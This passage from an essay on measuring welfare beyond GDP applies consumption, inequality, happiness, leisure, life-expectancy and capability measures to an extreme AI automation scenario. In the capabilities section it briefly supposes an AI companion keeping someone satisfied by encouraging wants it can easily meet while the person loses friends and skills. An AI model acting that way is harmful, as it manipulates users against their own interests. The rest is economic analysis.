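| Median real income | Income of the person in the middle, after inflation | Not in the model, but the middle worker's pay is 11.5% lower |
| Consumption of the poorest fifth | What they can use, after taxes and transfers | Not in the model |
| Leisure | Time outside paid work | Paid hours fall about 8%, entirely through unemployment |
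| Health and life expectancy | How long and how healthily people live | Not in the model |
| Security | The risk of a large loss | Unemployment is 11.9% instead of 3.8%, and 17.9% instead of 2.9% among office and professional workers |
| Relative position | Income compared with other people's | Office pay falls 34% relative to other pay; owners' income rises 81%, workers' 0.5% |
| Life satisfaction | How people rate their own lives | Not in the model |
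| Capabilities | What people are able to do and be | Not in the model |

The model has no families, taxes or deaths, so several rows of the table are empty. The figures for the middle worker, paid hours and relative pay combine numbers from the paper. Everyone in the model starts on the same wage. By 2030, out of every 100 people in the labour force, 12 are unemployed, about 47 have office or professional jobs, and about 41 do other work for much higher pay. The person in the middle by pay, counting the unemployed as the lowest paid, has an office job that pays 11.5 percent less than without AI, even though the average wage of people with jobs is 9.7 percent higher.

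In reality, office workers earn more on average than cleaners and carers, so the median worker might gain or lose. Low-paid workers do better in the scenario than the table suggests, because many of them hold the manual and care jobs whose pay rises by a third. But the scenario assumes that robots can't yet do those jobs.

### Output, the middle and the bottom

GDP leaves out unpaid work at home and most of the value of free products such as chatbots. In *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, Collis describes a broader measure, GDP-B, that adds the benefits of free and new goods. Counting Facebook alone would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to measured American growth from 2004 to 2017, and counting better smartphones would have added 0.63. GDP may therefore understate how much AI benefits people who use it at home.

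GDP could also overstate the gain, because it includes spending on data centres. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent larger than without AI. The returns in the model imply that the stock without AI would be worth about three and a half years of GDP, so the extra capital is worth about two years of GDP, and it has to be paid for in less than four years. Korinek and colleagues don't model saving decisions. Households would have to consume far less than the GDP figure suggests during construction, unless foreign investors supplied much of the money or chips got cheaper. If foreigners did pay, part of the extra income would belong to them.

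A few enormous incomes distort average income but not median income. The median wouldn't change, though, if the poorest tenth lost all their income, and it doesn't show how many hours people worked.

The consumption of the poorest fifth, after taxes and transfers, is the measure that best fits claims about the poorest people. It reflects benefits and lower prices as well as wages. It leaves out hours of work and health, and it can rise because people have borrowed or spent their savings. In the extreme scenario it could move either way. A low-paid builder would earn a third more, but a disabled person on a fixed benefit would pay more for anything that depends on manual work. If wages make up 60 percent of the price of home care, a 34 percent pay rise for carers adds about 20 percent to that price. Governments would largely decide how this group fared, because they set the benefits.

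### One number for welfare

*Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2016) combines consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality in a single measure. The measure is the change in American consumption that would make living as a random person in the United States as attractive as living as a random person in another country. By this measure, Western Europe is considerably closer to the United States than it is by GDP per person, and many developing countries are further behind.

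The measure uses the logarithm of consumption, so a 10 percent gain counts the same for a poor person as for a rich one. If leisure and length of life stay the same, the change in welfare is

change in log welfare = change in log average consumption − (change in v) / 2

where v is the variance of log consumption, the square of its spread. The last term is the cost of inequality. It comes from the usual shape of the distribution, in which most people consume less than the average and a few consume far more. The wider the spread, the further the typical person falls below the average.

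The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Korinek and colleagues' model. Suppose average consumption rises by 32 percent (0.278 in logs), as GDP does in the extreme scenario, and the spread of log consumption rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Someone richer than 84 percent of people would then consume about 2.5 times as much as the person in the middle, up from about 1.8 times. The extra inequality lowers log welfare by (0.81 − 0.36) / 2 = 0.225, which leaves a net gain of 0.053, or about 5 percent. If the spread instead rises to 1.0, the extra inequality lowers log welfare by 0.32, and overall welfare falls by about 4 percent.

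| Spread of log consumption afterwards | Average consumption | Jones and Klenow's welfare | Consumption of the poorest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (no change) | +32% | +32% | +32% |
| 0.75 | +32% | +19% | −2% |
| 0.9 | +32% | +5% | −28% |
| 1.0 | +32% | −4% | −42% |

With this kind of distribution, the welfare figure equals the change in the median person's consumption. If the final spread is between about 0.74 and 0.96, welfare rises while the poorest fifth become poorer. So even a measure that penalises inequality can show a gain when markets have not helped the poorest.

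The size of the penalty for inequality is also an ethical choice. If the measure gave more weight to the poor and so doubled the penalty, the 5 percent gain in the illustration would become a 16 percent loss.

The online *Appendix for “Beyond GDP?”* lists what Jones and Klenow's measure leaves out, including crime, the natural environment and the quality of people's health as opposed to how long they live. The measure gives everyone the same preferences and assumes that people don't care how they compare with their neighbours. It also describes a single point in time, so it handles rapid transitions badly. This is a serious limitation for AI, because much of the dispute is about people whose incomes would fall for ten years before they recovered.

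The snapshot also counts a steady income and an unstable one the same if they are equal in the survey year. Suppose two people each receive $50,000 a year on average, but one gets it every year while the other alternates between $90,000 and $10,000 and can't save or borrow. On the logarithmic scale, the unstable income is worth the same as a steady $30,000. In the extreme scenario, office and professional workers would face a much higher risk of unstable income. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The typical respondent expected someone who lost a job to AI in 2030 to need about eight months to find work in a new occupation, compared with three months for a normal job search.

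### Does more income make people happier?

Researchers can also ask people how their lives are going. Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of their life, often on a scale from 0 to 10. Emotional well-being is how people feel from day to day. These measures can pick up things that other statistics leave out, but people may grow used to bad conditions and report that they are satisfied.

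In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin observed that Americans had not become more satisfied on average despite decades of growth, although richer people tend to be happier than poorer ones at any given time. If this "Easterlin paradox" held everywhere, AI could make everyone richer without making people any more satisfied. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling, 2026) reviews the research since then. Using several large international surveys, Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that well-being rises with the logarithm of income across individuals, across countries and within countries over time, with no level of income at which it stopped rising. Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor later examined ten European countries from the early 1980s to 2018 and found no significant link between long-run growth and happiness. They attributed the trends in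 happiness mainly to how generous each country's welfare state was.

Fors Connolly and colleagues used data from about 178,000 respondents in 33 European countries, collected in four survey rounds between 2006 and 2023. When a country's GDP per person was 10 percent above its own average, life satisfaction was about 0.12 points higher on a ten-point scale and emotional well-being about 0.09 points higher. Earlier studies had found little connection between growth and emotions, perhaps because they asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day. In this survey, respondents reported how often they had felt happy, sad or depressed in the past week.

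If the same relationship held in the extreme scenario, a 32 percent rise in GDP would go with about a third of a point more life satisfaction. There are good reasons to expect a smaller gain. In several rich countries, including Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom, the relationship over time was close to zero or negative, though each country had only a few observations. When the researchers took account of how people felt about their own household's income, the link between GDP and life satisfaction disappeared. That test was exploratory, but it suggests that growth makes people more satisfied when it improves their own household's finances, and whether growth from AI would do so is in dispute.

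Studies of individuals disagree about whether happiness stops rising above some income. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that emotional well-being levelled off at about $75,000 a year. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau when people reported their feelings on their phones during the day. Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together, with Mellers as mediator, to reanalyse more than 1.7 million of these reports from 33,391 employed American adults (*Income and emotional well-being*, 2023). Among the least happy 15 to 20 percent, well-being rose with income up to about $100,000 and then hardly at all. For most people it kept rising, and among the happiest it rose faster above $100,000.

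"Income and emotional well-being: A conflict resolved" (2023) attributes the 2010 finding that happiness levels off at higher incomes to questions that couldn't distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones, because both gave the highest answers. The questions therefore measured unhappiness, and more money may not relieve some kinds of unhappiness, such as grief or depression, beyond a certain income.

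Later researchers have doubted the $100,000 threshold. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that Killingsworth and colleagues took it from the earlier study instead of estimating it from the data. Arslan found that a straight line against log income fitted about as well as a shape determined by the data, and that any flattening came only above $200,000, where the data include few people. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, also finds that the result depends on where researchers put the threshold, and reports evidence of a plateau at around $200,000. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* finds that algorithms free to fit any shape also closely follow the logarithmic one. A plateau at $200,000 would make little difference to a dispute about the poorest.

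If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, the same money helps poor people much more. A payment of $5,000 raises a $10,000 income by half and a $200,000 income by 2.5 percent, so it improves well-being about 16 times as much in the poorer household. This strongly supports sharing the gains, as long as income itself causes the difference in well-being. But most of this research compares different people at one time, and happier people may also earn more because they are happy.

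Income also explains very little of how people feel. In Killingsworth and colleagues' data, the typical person with a household income of $250,000 was only about five points happier on a 100-point scale than the typical person with $15,000. At that rate, an 11.5 percent pay cut would lower an office worker's mood by about 0.2 points, and a 34 percent raise would lift a builder's by about 0.5. By this measure, AI's effect on wages would barely matter, and people's work, health and relationships would matter far more. But all 33,391 people in the study had jobs, so it can't show how people would feel if they got the same income from the government and had no work.

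### Minding that others are richer

One explanation for Easterlin's paradox is that people compare themselves with others. A simple formula shows what this would mean for AI:

well-being = a × log(own income) − b × log(average income)

People care only about what they have if b is zero, and only about their relative position if b equals a. In the second case, growth that raises everyone's income equally makes nobody happier. Average income rises by 32 percent in the extreme scenario, so if b equals a, the builder whose pay rises by 34 percent is barely happier, and the office worker whose pay falls by 11.5 percent feels as if it had fallen by a third.

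The evidence suggests that b is above zero but gives no precise figure. *Relative income and its relationship with mental health in UK employees* cites a study of 5,000 British people in which well-being was more strongly linked to relative income than to absolute income. *Income and Well-Being* (2016) finds that both kinds of income reduce negative emotions, but only relative income increases positive ones. The European evidence is a reason to think that b is smaller than a, since people there were on average more satisfied when their whole country was richer.

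Thompson disagrees with Trammell and Patel about how much this would matter in a very rich world, arguing that envy can hide a real improvement. TBPN Digest's *AI, inequality, and the 22nd century* (2026) describes one of Thompson's examples. The United States had about as many passenger flights in total in 1965 as it had first-class flights in 2025. Ten times as many people can now fly, but those in economy see the people in first class and feel worse off.

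The example supports Thompson only because airlines can add seats. If a town has 90 flats and 100 households want to live there, the ten that can pay least will go without, however rich they are by past standards. Someone whose income stays the same while everyone else's triples will be outbid for housing near good schools, which is a material loss even if they feel no envy. So relative income matters most for things that AI can't make more of, such as homes in popular places.

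The answer also depends on whom people compare themselves with. An office worker may not care that the owner of an AI company has become a trillionaire but may care a lot that old classmates who became electricians can now afford a bigger house. In that case, the largest loss of relative position in the extreme scenario would come from gaps between groups of workers, and taxing the very rich would do little to reverse it.

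### Lost jobs and shorter weeks

In their appendix, Jones and Klenow assume everyone has 5,840 waking hours a year and count every hour that isn't paid work as leisure. Under this definition, caring for a sick parent is leisure, and a laid-off accountant who spends the year applying for jobs has as much leisure as a contented pensioner.

This matters for Alex Tabarrok's comparison between 40 percent unemployment and a three-day week. If 100 people earn $30 an hour, a three-day week gives each of them $720. With 40 percent unemployment, 60 people would each earn $1,200, and the government might tax each of them $240 to pay $360 to each of the other 40. The total is still $72,000, but on the logarithmic scale it is worth only as much as $648 each. Larger transfers could equalise incomes, but 60 people would still work five days a week while 40 did not work. Jones and Klenow's measure also counts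 that unequal leisure as a loss.

Losing a job harms people beyond the lost income. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* reviews research on adaptation, people's tendency to return to their usual level of well-being after good or bad events. People adapt fully to some major shocks, but studies have found long-lasting changes in well-being after unemployment. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* suggests why. Besides pay, work gives people a structure for their time, an identity, social contact, status, skills and bargaining power. A monthly payment replaces the pay but not these other benefits.

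This evidence comes from societies in which most adults work and unemployment carries a stigma. Most retired people don't regard having no job as a disaster. If 40 percent of adults had no work and nobody blamed them, they might cope better than unemployed people do now. Dambisa Moyo, an economist and member of the House of Lords, is less hopeful. Lichtenberg quotes her as saying that many countries already have large numbers of young men with nothing to do. She compares this with John Maynard Keynes's worry about how people would fill their days once they worked only 15 hours a week.

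A shorter week is more promising. Kahneman and Deaton found that a weekend affected people's mood about as much as a fourfold difference in income. If two extra days off each had the usual weekend effect, people on a three-day week could lose about a third of their pay and feel as good on average as before. At their current hourly pay they would lose 40 percent, so a modest rise in hourly pay would leave them better off. This calculation is rough, since people may enjoy weekends partly because their friends are also free, and people's extra days off might not fall on the same days. It also doesn't apply to someone who can't pay the rent on two-thirds of their present income.

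So far, AI has not clearly given workers more free time. Lichtenberg describes a University of California, Berkeley study in which technology workers using AI felt more capable but also busier and less able to disconnect. Researchers at Boston Consulting Group found more mental fatigue among people who constantly supervised several AI tools. In the extreme scenario, all of the reduction in paid hours comes from unemployment, because employers in the model cannot shorten the work week.

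### Could longer lives outweigh lost income?

Tabarrok thinks people underestimate what AI could do for medicine. In his interview with Lichtenberg, he cites work by the economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel and puts the value of curing cancer at $50 trillion. He says even a 10 percent fall in cancer deaths would be transformative. The article calls the $50 trillion a boost to the world economy, but estimates of this kind put a dollar value on the extra years people would live, which is not income they could spend on food or rent.

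If the value of reducing cancer deaths is proportional to the reduction, a 10 percent fall would be worth $5 trillion and a complete cure $50 trillion. Replacing the income that office and professional workers lose in the extreme scenario would take about 9 percent of GDP a year, or $2.7 trillion in a $30 trillion economy. The 10 percent fall would therefore be worth less than two years of that lost income, and a complete cure more than 18 years.

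Jones and Klenow's figures can be used to compare consumption with length of life for one person. They value the remaining life of a 40-year-old American at $5.86 million, or about 170 years of average consumption at that age. If this person has 40 years left, each year of life is worth a little more than four years' consumption. The table shows how much longer the person would have to live to make up for a permanent fall in consumption, without discounting future years.

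| Permanent fall in consumption | Extra years of life needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 |
| 11.5% (the fall in office pay) | 1.2 |
| 50% | 7.8 |

So medical progress could plausibly outweigh a moderate pay cut, as Tabarrok's argument suggests, but it would have to be extraordinary to make up for losing half of one's consumption. The comparison is more favorable to AI over a lifetime than at a single point in time, because AI may cure the cancer of a 70-year-old accountant who lost work at 45, though the accountant would still have to get by in the years between.

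The argument is much weaker for poor countries on this measure. Jones and Klenow value the remaining life of a 40-year-old in Malawi at less than 13 years of consumption. An extra year of life there is therefore worth less than one year's consumption, compared with more than four years' consumption in the United States. The value is low because people in Malawi have little to spend, not because they value their lives less. Jones and Klenow warn that the formula may understate welfare in the poorest countries. Anyone who thinks a year of life matters equally everywhere should reject this part of the measure, and medical progress would then count for much more in poor countries.

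New treatments also have to reach people. Drugs are usually cheap to copy, but a patent can keep a drug's price high for years, and a diagnosis does little good without a clinic to treat the disease. In countries where health insurance comes through work, people who lose their jobs could also lose access to better medicine. A public system that paid for treatment regardless of employment would solve that problem. This is one reason the medical argument fits better with planned sharing than with markets alone.

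### What people are able to do

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen would judge a society by people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as staying healthy, getting an education, moving about safely and taking part in public life. He argues that income and satisfaction are both incomplete measures. Someone fasting for religious reasons may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the first could have chosen to eat. Two people with the same income can also have very different capabilities, for example if one of them needs a wheelchair and lives in a town with no ramps.

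Capabilities are the best measure of what a household could gain from free AI services. An AI tutor might give a child in a remote village the chance to learn mathematics, even if the family's income and measured consumption don't change. But being able to pass an exam is worth less if it doesn't lead to a job or college place, so the same tutor could add much more to one child's capabilities than to another's.

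*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* applies this approach to advanced AI. It treats health, security, relationships and control over one's own life as separate goods, and sets minimum levels below which a gain in one can't make up for a loss in another. On this view, longer lives for most people would not compensate for a minority who couldn't afford to eat. The paper also raises a problem with life satisfaction as a measure. An AI companion might keep someone satisfied by encouraging wants that it can easily meet, while the person loses friends and skills. A survey of life satisfaction would miss these losses, which an assessment of capabilities would record.

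The main weakness is that there is no agreed list of capabilities or minimum levels. The United Nations' Human Development Index is a simple attempt, combining life expectancy, schooling and national income, but it leaves out political freedom and inequality. The more a measure includes, the more its result depends on the judgement of whoever chose the list. A critic of AI could set the minimum levels so high that no economy passed, and a supporter could leave out anything that was getting worse.

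Political influence would probably belong on most lists of capabilities, and it is the capability that depends least on how much an economy produces. People who live on generous payments from governments or AI companies could be rich, healthy and satisfied but unable to stop anyone from ending the payments. Their consumption would not change until the payments stopped, but a measure of capabilities would show the loss much earlier, when they lost the power to object.
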